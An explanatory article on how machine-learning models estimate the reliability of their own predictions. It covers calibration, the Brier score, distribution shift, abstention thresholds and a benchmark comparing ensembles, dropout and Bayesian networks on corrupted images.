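# Can AI systems recognise when their own predictions are unreliable?

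## What it means for a model to know the limits of its predictions

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with how much to trust a prediction. A machine-learning model is a program that learns a pattern from past examples and applies it to new cases. For example, a model trained on thousands of eye scans and the doctors' diagnoses can estimate the probability of retinal disease in a new scan. Anyone using that estimate needs to know when it is reliable. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the goal as a system that signals when it is more likely to be wrong, neither too often nor too rarely, and call this an open research problem. Many of the ideas are older than the systems they are now applied to. In the 1950s, meteorologists were scoring probability forecasts, and engineers were already asking when a character-recognition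 machine should decline to answer.

The word "unpredictable" can mean that the world is noisy, that the model lacks relevant data, or that the model's own behaviour is hard to foresee. A fair coin is noisy, so even the best possible model gives heads a 50% chance and is wrong half the time. A model lacks relevant data if it is given a teenager's eye scan when its developers had only scans of adults. The eye is either diseased or healthy, and a doctor with the right experience might find the case easy. Rudner and Toner give an example of behaviour that is hard to foresee. In an early conversation, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish, and then went back to the falcon. Neither is a mammal, and the question involves no noise, but the user could not foresee the chatbot's output. Whether a system can forecast its own output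 is a separate question from whether it can forecast the world.

### Noise and ignorance

Statisticians call uncertainty *aleatoric* when it comes from chance or noise in the world, as with the coin toss, and *epistemic* when it comes from a model's lack of knowledge, as with the teenager's scan. More data or a better model could reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more training data would not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

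*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) matches each kind of uncertainty with a reason for a model to decline a case. In ambiguity rejection, the model declines cases close to the boundary between two answers, where noise makes errors likely. In novelty rejection, it declines cases far from anything in its training data. The paper's example is a medical model with a filter that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training set.

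A common formula for separating the two starts from a set of candidate models that all fit the training data. It measures uncertainty in bits, where a fifty-fifty prediction counts as one bit and a certain prediction as zero:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the candidates (aleatoric) + disagreement among the candidates (epistemic)

Suppose two candidate models both give a new patient a 50% chance of disease. Their average is 50% and the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric because the candidates agree on the probability. Now suppose one candidate gives 0% and the other 100%. The average and the total are unchanged, but the whole bit is now epistemic because each candidate is certain of its answer. A user who sees only the 50% cannot tell these situations apart. Ensembles apply this idea by running several models and treating their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

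Researchers dispute how clearly the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions and illustrates the conflict with the case of the two opposed candidates. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here for a school that defines it as disagreement between candidates. It is near zero for a school that counts the remaining candidates, since the data have already ruled out all but two. Researchers who define it as distance from the training data cannot answer until they know how much data lies nearby.

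What counts as aleatoric uncertainty isn't fixed either. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss counts as chance only until someone measures the coin's physical state. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly observes that supposedly irreducible uncertainty in data can shrink once somebody records another feature of each case. For example, a blood test could resolve an ambiguous scan.

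Estimates of noise (aleatoric uncertainty) and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite work by Mucsányi and others, who computed both with a wide range of methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The estimates of noise were about as good at picking out unfamiliar inputs as the estimates of ignorance, although only ignorance should rise on such inputs. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that poor estimation is not the whole explanation, because the two terms interact even in a simple linear model, so no exact split exists. The distinction is still useful for thinking about the causes of uncertainty, but a number labelled "epistemic" deserves some suspicion.

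*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses an example with unfamiliar inputs to challenge the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more training data can reduce. In a world with two regions, all the training data come from region 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. The model must then predict the label in region 1, which is fixed by a hidden switch that is equally likely to be on or off. More examples from region 0 would reveal nothing about the switch, but a single example from region 1 would reveal its setting. The model's uncertainty about region 1 is not aleatoric, because someone who knew the setting would have none. It is not epistemic by the usual definition either, because more training data from region 0 would never reduce it.

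Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove. The result also applies to regions that are rare in the data rather than absent. If one example in a million comes from the unfamiliar region, a model trained on ten thousand examples will learn almost nothing about it. The construction is artificial and doesn't show how often real problems look like this, but it does show that collecting more of the same kind of data won't necessarily cover everything eventually.

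### Calibration and the Brier score

Whatever the source of the uncertainty, a user can check whether the stated probabilities match what happens. A model is *calibrated* if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability come true, and likewise for every other value. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so a user can't judge it from a single one. Rudner and Toner illustrate the benefit with the eye scans. A doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease quite differently from one with a 30% chance, even though a yes-or-no classifier would label both healthy.

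The oldest standard measure of probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, which Brier introduced in 1950. For one forecast it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a series is the average, and lower is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Under such a score, called a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

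Because the Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, forecasting 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while forecasting 100% has an expected penalty of 0.30. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, and the forecaster would do better to feign certainty.

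The table below applies the score to ten invented days and three invented models. It rained on five of the ten days.

| Day | Rain? | Calibrated model | Squared error | Base-rate model | Squared error | Overconfident model | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 97% | 0.0009 |
| 2 | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 97% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 97% | 0.0009 |
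| 4 | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 97% | 0.0009 |
| 5 | no | 80% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 | 97% | 0.9409 |
| 6 | no | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 3% | 0.0009 |
| 7 | no | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 3% | 0.0009 |
| 8 | no | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 3% | 0.0009 |
| 9 | no | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 | 3% | 0.0009 |
| 10 | yes | 20% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 | 3% | 0.9409 |
| **Average** | | | **0.16** | | **0.25** | | **0.189** |

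A base-rate model gives the overall frequency of rain as its forecast every day. If it forecasts a 50% chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on five of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses this kind of model to explain why calibration alone is insufficient. A good model must also distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

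The Brier score captures both demands, and a standard decomposition, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out, separates them:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty here is the variance of the outcomes, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for all three models. Resolution measures how far the frequency of rain within each group of equal forecasts differs from the overall frequency. Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities differ from the frequencies in those groups. The base-rate model has no resolution and no miscalibration, so it scores 0.25. The calibrated model sorts the days into a group where it rains on 80% of days and a group where it rains on 20%, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and its score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The overconfident model sorts the days the same way and has the same resolution, but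 its miscalibration adds (0.97 − 0.80)² = 0.029 to its score.

Ten forecasts are far too few for a real test. Even if a model's 97% forecasts were right 97% of the time, it would still get at least one wrong in about one of every seven sets of five.

A forecaster can also be calibrated without understanding what it predicts, so calibration alone is limited evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, cite a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra showing that a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes are. In their terms, expertise shows in how forecasts sort the cases, which resolution measures.

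### When the data change

A calibration test, like a Brier score, describes an average over a particular collection of cases, so its result may not hold under *distribution shift*, when the data a model receives in use differ from the data developers trained it on. Rudner and Toner's example is a self-driving car that was trained on the roads of San Francisco and then has to drive in snow in Boston. Statisticians distinguish three main kinds of shift, each of which can spoil calibration in a different way: a change in the inputs, in the frequencies of the outcomes, or in the relation between the two.

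Under *covariate shift*, the mix of cases changes, but each kind of case still has the same outcomes at the same rates. A calibrated model can become miscalibrated as a result. Suppose a model gives every scan in a group an 80% chance of showing disease. Three quarters of the scans are sharp, and 90% of those show disease; the rest are blurred, and 50% of those do. Overall, 80% show disease, so the model is calibrated. If a new clinic's older camera makes three quarters of the scans blurred, the true share falls to 60%, but the model still gives 80%. The original test could not have revealed this problem, because the model's underestimate for sharp scans and overestimate for blurred ones cancelled out in the original mix.

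*Label shift* is a change in how often each outcome occurs, as when a disease becomes rarer or more common but diseased and healthy eyes each look the same as before. A model calibrated in a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill will overstate the risk if it is used to screen a population in which 5% are. In the clinic, a scan with a stated probability of 80% had odds of 4 to 1 in favour of disease. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence, multiplies those odds by 5/95, giving about 0.21 to 1, or a probability of 17%. The stated risk is therefore nearly five times too high, even though the model reads the scans as well as it did in the clinic. Anyone who knows the new frequency can make this correction by hand, and *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that a correction based on estimated frequencies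 can do almost as well.

In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so the same input leads to a different result. For example, doctors might revise the diagnostic criteria so that a scan that counted as healthy last year now counts as diseased. Reweighting old cases can't fix this, because their labels follow the old criteria.

The user seldom knows which kind of shift has occurred. Checking calibration requires true outcomes, and *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) notes that these are often unavailable once a model is in use. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new data from the inputs alone without making assumptions about the nature of the shift.

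Suppose scans with dark spots become twice as common. A spotted scan carries the same risk of disease as before if only the mix of patients has changed, but a higher risk if the disease itself has spread. The undiagnosed scans look identical in both cases.

Training with a proper scoring rule does not ensure reliable probabilities on inputs unlike the training data. Many models learn by minimising the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that penalises confident errors heavily. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads towards the true probabilities for the training distribution, but it places no constraint on the model's output in regions that the training data never reached. An ordinary classifier has a further problem with an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, meaning an input of a kind that the training data did not contain or barely contained, because its probabilities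 must add up to 100% over the answers it has. Rudner and Toner describe a system for reading handwritten postcodes that, when there is a squashed bug on the page, can only divide its confidence among the ten digits. Separate detectors for such inputs exist, but they too have to work without examples of everything that might turn up.

### Whether to answer

How much a model needs to know the limits of its predictions depends on how harmful its errors would be. *Abstention* means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person or a safer fallback. Chow (1957), in a paper on recognition systems, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the system with the lowest risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021)
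states the resulting rule in general form, crediting it to Chow's 1970 work. Under this rule, a system abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining.

In the simplest case a right answer costs nothing, an error costs W and an abstention costs A. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. Answering is therefore the cheaper choice only when (1 − p) × W is less than A, which rearranges to

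p > 1 − A/W

Suppose an error carries a penalty of 100 and an abstention a penalty of 5, roughly as when a missed diagnosis is twenty times as bad as asking a specialist to take another look. The confidence threshold for answering is then 1 − 5/100 = 95%. A model that is 97% sure should answer, because its expected penalty is only 3. A model that is 80% sure should abstain and take the penalty of 5, because answering would carry an expected penalty of 20.

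Now suppose that the model assigns 97% probability to its answers but is right only 80% of the time. It clears the threshold, so it answers, and its true expected loss is 20 per case instead of the 5 it would lose by abstaining. The overconfident model in the rain table put 97% on one outcome or the other every day and was right on eight days out of ten. Over the ten days it would lose 200, while the calibrated model, with the same information, would abstain each time and lose 50. Foster and Hart show more generally that when forecasts are scored by the losses from acting on them, the calibration part of the score is exactly the regret, which is the avoidable loss from having trusted the forecasts. Here the regret is 15 per case.

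This was hard to see from the Brier scores, which ranked the overconfident model well ahead of the base-rate model (0.189 against 0.25, where lower is better), even though at these costs the base-rate model would abstain at a cost of only 5 per case. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the choice of score should depend on how the forecasts will be used. Resolution also helps only where it changes a decision. With a threshold of 95%, the calibrated model does no better than the base-rate model, since neither ever answers. If the cost of abstaining rises to 30, the threshold falls to 70%, and the calibrated model answers every time at a cost of 20, while the base-rate model still abstains at a cost of 30.

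The same reasoning offers one way to resolve the dispute over kinds of uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use these two terms for too many distinct quantities. They propose starting from the decision and defining uncertainty as the loss one expects from the best available action, given one's beliefs. With losses of 100 and 5, a stated 97% gives an uncertainty of 3, and anything below 95% gives an uncertainty of 5. The definition is clear and practical but, as they stress, subjective, so the overconfident model's uncertainty is 3 even though its actual losses average 20.

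*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. Errors in the probabilities therefore do no harm unless they move a case across the threshold. A model that states 99% but is right 96% of the time still answers when it should. When an error does move a case across, its direction matters a great deal. Abstaining needlessly loses at most the penalty for abstaining, which is 5 in the example, while answering when the model should have abstained can lose up to 95.

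Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Separate thresholds for different answers can recover part of the performance lost to inexact probabilities, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000). It can also be hard to weigh abstentions against errors, for example when errors harm patients and abstentions take up a specialist's time. Franc and colleagues analyse two alternatives that don't require this comparison. One fixes a tolerable error rate and seeks the highest *answer rate*, the share of cases that the system answers itself; the other fixes the answer rate and seeks the fewest errors. Both lead to the same kind of threshold, and both require only that the model rank its cases correctly from safest to riskiest,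 which is a weaker requirement than calibration. But developers usually set the threshold on a held-out sample of past data, as Ruggieri and Pugnana describe, and a threshold that kept errors to 1% on last year's scans may not do so on scans from a different camera.

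## Image classifiers tested on increasingly corrupted pictures

Researchers can imitate a change of camera by damaging test pictures a little more at each step. They still know what every picture shows, so they can check a classifier's probabilities against the truth. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of this kind. They trained classifiers on clean data and measured accuracy and calibration as the test data got worse. The networks are old, but the comparison covered the basic methods that most later ones build on.

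### The design of the benchmark

The main tests used two standard collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 contains very small pictures in ten classes, such as ships, trucks and aeroplanes. ImageNet contains more than a million larger pictures in a thousand classes. The researchers applied 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, to the test pictures at five strengths each, which gave 80 damaged versions of each test set. The damage changes how a picture looks but not its correct label, so this is a covariate shift.

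Smaller experiments used other kinds of data. One network read handwritten digits that the researchers had rotated or moved sideways. Another sorted newsgroup posts by topic, and a third predicted clicks on online advertisements from 37 million examples. In several experiments the researchers also gave the networks inputs that belonged to none of their classes, such as pictures of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 network.

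They measured the results with the Brier score, summing the squared errors over all classes, so a model that gives each of ten classes 10% scores 0.90 and a perfect one scores 0. They also used the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, they sorted the predictions into groups of similar confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. This measure is not a proper scoring rule, and a model that always predicts the base rates would get a perfect result.

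### Softmax probabilities and temperature scaling

The simplest method in the comparison takes the network's own output at face value. The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Softmax turns a network's scores of 4, 2 and 0 into probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%, and the largest is the network's confidence. The probabilities are always positive and add up to 100%, but the network may not be right on 87% of such pictures. Its confidence can even rise on pictures far from the training data.

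*Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues proposed for modern networks in 2017, corrects the probabilities after training. It divides every score by the same number T, the temperature:

p(class k) = exp(z_k/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + exp(z_2/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

With T = 2, the scores above become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The leading class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on clean examples they held back from training.

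Temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's scores by a constant called the temperature, can leave the classifier overconfident when pictures are corrupted. For example, a classifier with two classes might be 97% confident on clean pictures but get only 90% of them right. The gap between its two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about 3.5 at 97% and 2.2 at 90%, so the right temperature is 3.5/2.2, or about 1.6. If blurring the pictures cuts accuracy to 70% but leaves the gap at 3.5, the right temperature would be about 4.1. The classifier still uses 1.6, so it still reports 90% confidence.

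Adjusting a classifier's confidence with a single number fitted on clean pictures can correct its average overconfidence on those pictures, but the number is the same whether or not a particular picture is blurred. With two classes, the adjustment also leaves the ranking of cases by confidence unchanged, so it does not help a system that abstains on a fixed share of its least confident cases.

### Averaging over several networks

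The other main methods average the predictions of many versions of a network. *Monte Carlo dropout*, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, gets these versions from a single trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same picture through the network many times and average the results. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 runs per picture for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

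A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of one fixed value for each. Settings of the weights that explain the training data well get a high probability, and the prediction is an average over all settings:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the picture, y the class, D the training data and w a setting of the weights. When many settings fit the data, their predictions differ and the average becomes less confident. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. *Variational inference* replaces the true distribution over the weights with a simpler one, usually a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the curves to match the true distribution as closely as possible. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), notes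 that this doubles the number of values to learn, since each weight needs a centre and a width.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed *deep ensembles* in 2017. Developers train the same network several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights, and average the probabilities. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks. Training can produce many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, methods that sample several of these solutions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates. Dropout and variational inference mostly sample around a single solution.

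Averaging an ensemble's predictions reduces confidence where its networks differ, even if each network is highly confident. If half the networks give "ship" a probability of 95% for a badly blurred picture and the other half give "truck" 95%, the average is close to 50% for each label.

### How an ensemble separates noise from ignorance

The members of an ensemble can serve as the candidate models in the formula that splits total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The measure behind that formula is *entropy*, which for two classes and a probability p is

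H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and disagreement is that total minus the members' average entropy. If two members give one of two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, their average is 50%, so the total is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits are disagreement. If both members gave 50%, the total would also be 1 bit, but none of it would be disagreement.

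The disagreement term is also called mutual information, because it is how much one would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which member is correct. The labels vary between papers. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which advocates a different approach, uses the same formula but calls the total "aleatoric". Gillis and Trappenberg treat the split as a modelling convention.

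Disagreement also misses any mistake that the members share. If ten networks learned from the same clear-weather photographs and all give a ship in fog a 95% probability of being an aeroplane, the average is 95% and the disagreement is zero. Ovadia and colleagues scored the averaged predictions in their benchmark, so their results are evidence for averaging but don't show how well the split works.

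### What happened as the pictures got worse

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the damage increased, but some deteriorated far more than others. The table gives Ovadia and colleagues' results for the damaged versions of each test set. Calibration error is in percentage points, and a quarter of the damaged versions had an error above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median calibration error | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | CIFAR-10: median Brier score | ImageNet: median calibration error | ImageNet: upper quartile | ImageNet: median Brier score |
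|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 | 0.425 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 0.392 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 0.349 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 0.754 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 6.4 | 18.7 | 0.363 | – | – | – |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 3.7 | 11.0 | 0.299 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 0.667 |

Temperature scaling did well when the corruption was mild. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 for the ensemble. At the upper quartile, its error was eight times as large, while the ensemble's was less than four times as large. A developer who compared the two only on clean or slightly blurred pictures could easily have chosen temperature scaling, even though the ensemble was better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

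The ImageNet results for dropout show why the benchmark needed more than one measure. Dropout's median calibration error was less than half the plain network's, but its Brier score was worse. Its probabilities were closer to how often its predictions were correct, but they separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The base-rate model that always forecasts a 50% chance of rain has the same weakness to a greater degree.

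An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one, so its advantage might have come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters (pattern detectors) in the plain and dropout networks. The larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated on pictures with medium or heavy damage. The first five networks provided most of an ensemble's benefit, although going up to 50 still helped a little.

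The main argument against ensembles is that ten networks need ten times the computing and storage of one, both in training and in use. Dropout needs many runs but only one stored network, and temperature scaling adds almost no computing or storage. The researchers also tried less demanding forms of dropout and variational inference that vary only the last layer. On damaged CIFAR-10 pictures these did worse than the plain network. A plausible reason is that all the variations share the earlier layers, so if blur distorts the features those layers produce, every variation receives the same distorted features.

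Temperature scaling did worst on the advertising data. The researchers replaced a growing share of the categories in each record with random ones, to imitate how categories appear and vanish online. Temperature scaling worsened the plain network's median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391 and also increased its calibration error. About a quarter of the advertisements led to a click, so a model that predicted a 25% chance of a click every time would score roughly 0.375. The plain network therefore did no better than a model that ignored its input, with or without temperature scaling. The ensemble scored 0.366, and dropout did better than the ensemble once more than 60% of the categories were replaced.

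The ranking was also different on handwritten digits, where the variational network had the lowest accuracy on clean images but the best Brier score by a wide margin on heavily rotated or shifted ones. It was hard to train on larger problems. The researchers had to alter the CIFAR-10 network to accommodate it, gave no ImageNet results for it, and left it out of the advertising plots because it performed so poorly. New methods are usually tested on digits first, and those results alone would have favoured a method that didn't scale.

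None of the methods dealt well with inputs from outside the classes the networks were trained on. When the digit networks received letters in various typefaces, most gave confident answers. In a harder test, networks trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences received sequences from those ten mixed with sequences from 60 others. Even for the best method, the ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

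### Why more exact Bayesian inference can do worse

Bayesian networks can do worse on corrupted pictures than a single network trained in the ordinary way, even when their averaging is closer to exact than variational inference allows. Izmailov and colleagues found this in 2021 using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that takes a great deal of computation but draws weights from something close to the true distribution. The same networks did well on clean test data. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this work as a gold-standard reference and note that approximations requiring less computation often differ from it substantially.

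Their explanation concerns parts of the input that never vary in training. In the handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so their value is zero. A weight that multiplies zero has no effect on the output, so the training data provide no information about it. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes such a weight towards zero. Exact Bayesian inference leaves it as uncertain as it was at the start, so the sampled networks have random values for it.

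The random weights do no harm until a test picture has noise in the corners. An ordinary network multiplies this noise by nearly zero, so it has little effect, but the Bayesian networks multiply it by their random weights, which disturbs their predictions. The same happens with any combination of pixels that stays constant in training, although each pixel may vary by itself. Even if the sampled networks disagree and this lowers confidence, averaging over them can greatly reduce accuracy on pictures that an ordinary network classifies correctly.

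The Bayesian method is working as designed here. It starts from an assumption about the weights, called the *prior*, which determines the result wherever the data provide no information. A bell curve of the same width for every weight is a convenient prior, but it assumes that unseen variation in the corners probably matters. Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed priors that take account of which directions vary in the training data. More computing can bring a network closer to the exact answer under its prior, but it can't fix a prior that is unsuited to the damaged pictures.

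### Newer methods and rival measures

Deep ensembles were still the standard for comparison in 2026. Gillis and Trappenberg sort the methods into five families: Bayesian networks, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, approximations to ensembles that need less computation, and methods that need only the last layer or a single run. They rate deep ensembles as the "gold standard" for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, though the ratings are qualitative judgements drawn from published results. Much of the newer work tries to get the same benefit with less computation. Snapshot ensembles, for example, save several versions of one network during a single training run in which the step size repeatedly rises and falls. Some single-run methods that measure how far an input lies from the training data need little computation and match the best methods at flagging unfamiliar inputs.

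The survey also separates the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises them. A dropout network and an ensemble both produce a set of probabilities, and a user can compute the total entropy, the disagreement or some other quantity from either set. If a paper reports a better result for a new method with a new measure, the improvement may therefore come from only one of them.

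Ray and Srivastava (2026) argue in *VOLTA* that much of the added complexity is unnecessary. Their system uses a fixed, previously trained network to describe a picture with 512 numbers. A small second network turns these into a point on a sphere, and the prediction depends on how close the point is to a learned *prototype* for each class. Earlier versions had several extra training objectives, but this one keeps only the standard objective for classifiers and finishes with temperature scaling.

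The study compared VOLTA with ten other methods, including Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. VOLTA reached up to 86.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and had a calibration error of 1.0 points, compared with 4.4 to 10.2 for the other methods. It scored 0.802 at telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, meaning it gave a random unfamiliar input higher uncertainty than a random familiar one about 80% of the time.

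The comparison is less informative than it appears because VOLTA started with an advantage. Its fixed network had already been trained on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, while most of its rivals shared a small network trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Better features could explain much of the difference. The rivals also include no ordinary deep ensemble, although the abstract mentions "ensemble methods". The results support the conclusion that a simple classifier on top of good features can be well calibrated, but they don't show that it would beat an ensemble built on the same features.

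Manchingal and colleagues object more fundamentally to using a single probability distribution to express ignorance. In their example, the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard pack of cards is 1 in 52. A forecaster might give the same answer for an unknown pack, which might contain jokers, duplicates or gaps, so the probability alone would not show that the pack was unknown. They recommend *second-order* measures, which express uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, such as a *credal set*, which is a range of probability distributions. The two ensemble members that gave 90% and 10% would yield a range from 10% to 90%, while the two that both gave 50% would yield a single point.

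Two ImageNet-style photographs chosen to fool classifiers, one of a pelican and one of a pug, illustrate the benefit. A conventional network and a second-order network both misclassified them, but the conventional network was 87% and 95% confident, while the second-order network was 4% and 33% confident. A larger comparison on CIFAR-10 tested four second-order models against a plain network, two kinds of ensemble and two Bayesian methods. The four did best at detecting unfamiliar pictures and combined high accuracy with low calibration error. However, two photographs are weak evidence, and members of the team that ran the comparison developed most of the four second-order models, so independent replication would add a lot.

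The argument about the pack of cards is convincing but limited, because ensembles already keep the distinction if one looks at each member's prediction before averaging. One of the four models in the comparison is a "wrapper" that turns the output of an ordinary ensemble or Bayesian network into a range. The system also needs a rule for turning a range into a decision. If the threshold for answering is 95% and the range runs from 90% to 99%, for example, the rule might be to answer only when the lower end clears the threshold. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that sets of distributions can require a lot of computation, that most of their methods come without statistical guarantees, and that the field has no accepted score for comparing such predictions with ordinary ones.

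### Rejecting uncertain predictions in running computer systems

A benchmark can show that uncertainty rises on damaged inputs, but the practical value depends on what a system does next. *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure*, a study by Gohil, Stojkovic and other researchers at MIT and Google for the 2026 MLSys conference, tested this on three computer engineering tasks. In each, the system discards a prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold and uses a fallback instead.

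The first task was to predict how much memory bandwidth a server design would need, meaning how fast data must move to and from its memory. The researchers trained six kinds of model on 1.2 million measurements from four types of Google server. The models' average error was between 6.6% and 8.5% on those types, but between 56% and 94% on a fifth type, called Amber. A Bayesian neural network also had a high error on Amber, 47.7%, but the spread of its predictions was 15.6 gigabytes per second, compared with 1.2 on the familiar types.

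A warning that went off for every new server would be of little use, so the researchers retrained the network on only two server types and tested it on three new ones. Two of these resembled the training servers, and the network predicted them with errors of about 12% and 13% and spreads of 3.4 and 1.9. For the third, Amber, the spread was 15. Designers could therefore use the network for the first two and run a slow simulation for Amber. The image benchmark was designed to test for this behaviour, although three new server types are a small test.

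The second task was to allocate processors to a social-network application as its load grew. Sinan, an existing system, had learned from loads of up to 150 users. At 200 users, 5% of requests missed their performance targets, and at 450 users more than 22% did. The researchers treated Sinan as fixed, so they could not replace it with a Bayesian network. Instead, they added a method called *conformal prediction*, which uses a record of the model's errors on 3,850 past cases. For each new case, the method gives more weight to errors on similar cases, finds the size that 90% of the weighted errors stay below, and extends an interval by that amount on either side of the prediction.

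When the interval was wider than 15% of the prediction, the system switched to a simple rule that adds processors when the existing ones are busy. This cut violations by 2 to 11%, with similar processor use. A Bayesian network built for comparison cut them by 4 to 16%. A more cautious rule without machine learning avoided more violations than any of these methods, but used up to three times as many processors. Conformal prediction guarantees how often its intervals contain the true value, but the standard guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the recorded ones, so it doesn't carry over to a load the system has never handled.

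In the third task, a model predicts whether a storage drive will respond slowly and redirects the request if so. The choice of method came down to speed, since a typical request takes about 100 microseconds. The Bayesian network needed 238 microseconds for one prediction, and conformal prediction with a thousand recorded cases needed about 500. With only a hundred cases, conformal prediction was faster but classed 99.84% of requests as uncertain, so almost none were left to the model. The remaining option, measuring how far a request lay from the centre of the training data, took 7 microseconds.

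The system sent distant requests to both drives and used whichever response came first. With the simplest measure of distance, it did this for about 5% of requests and cut the average delay by 12%. The delay that only one request in a thousand exceeded fell by 56%. A more elaborate measure that allows for correlations in the data cut these delays by 18% and 57%, but it flagged about 17% of requests, so the researchers preferred the simple one.

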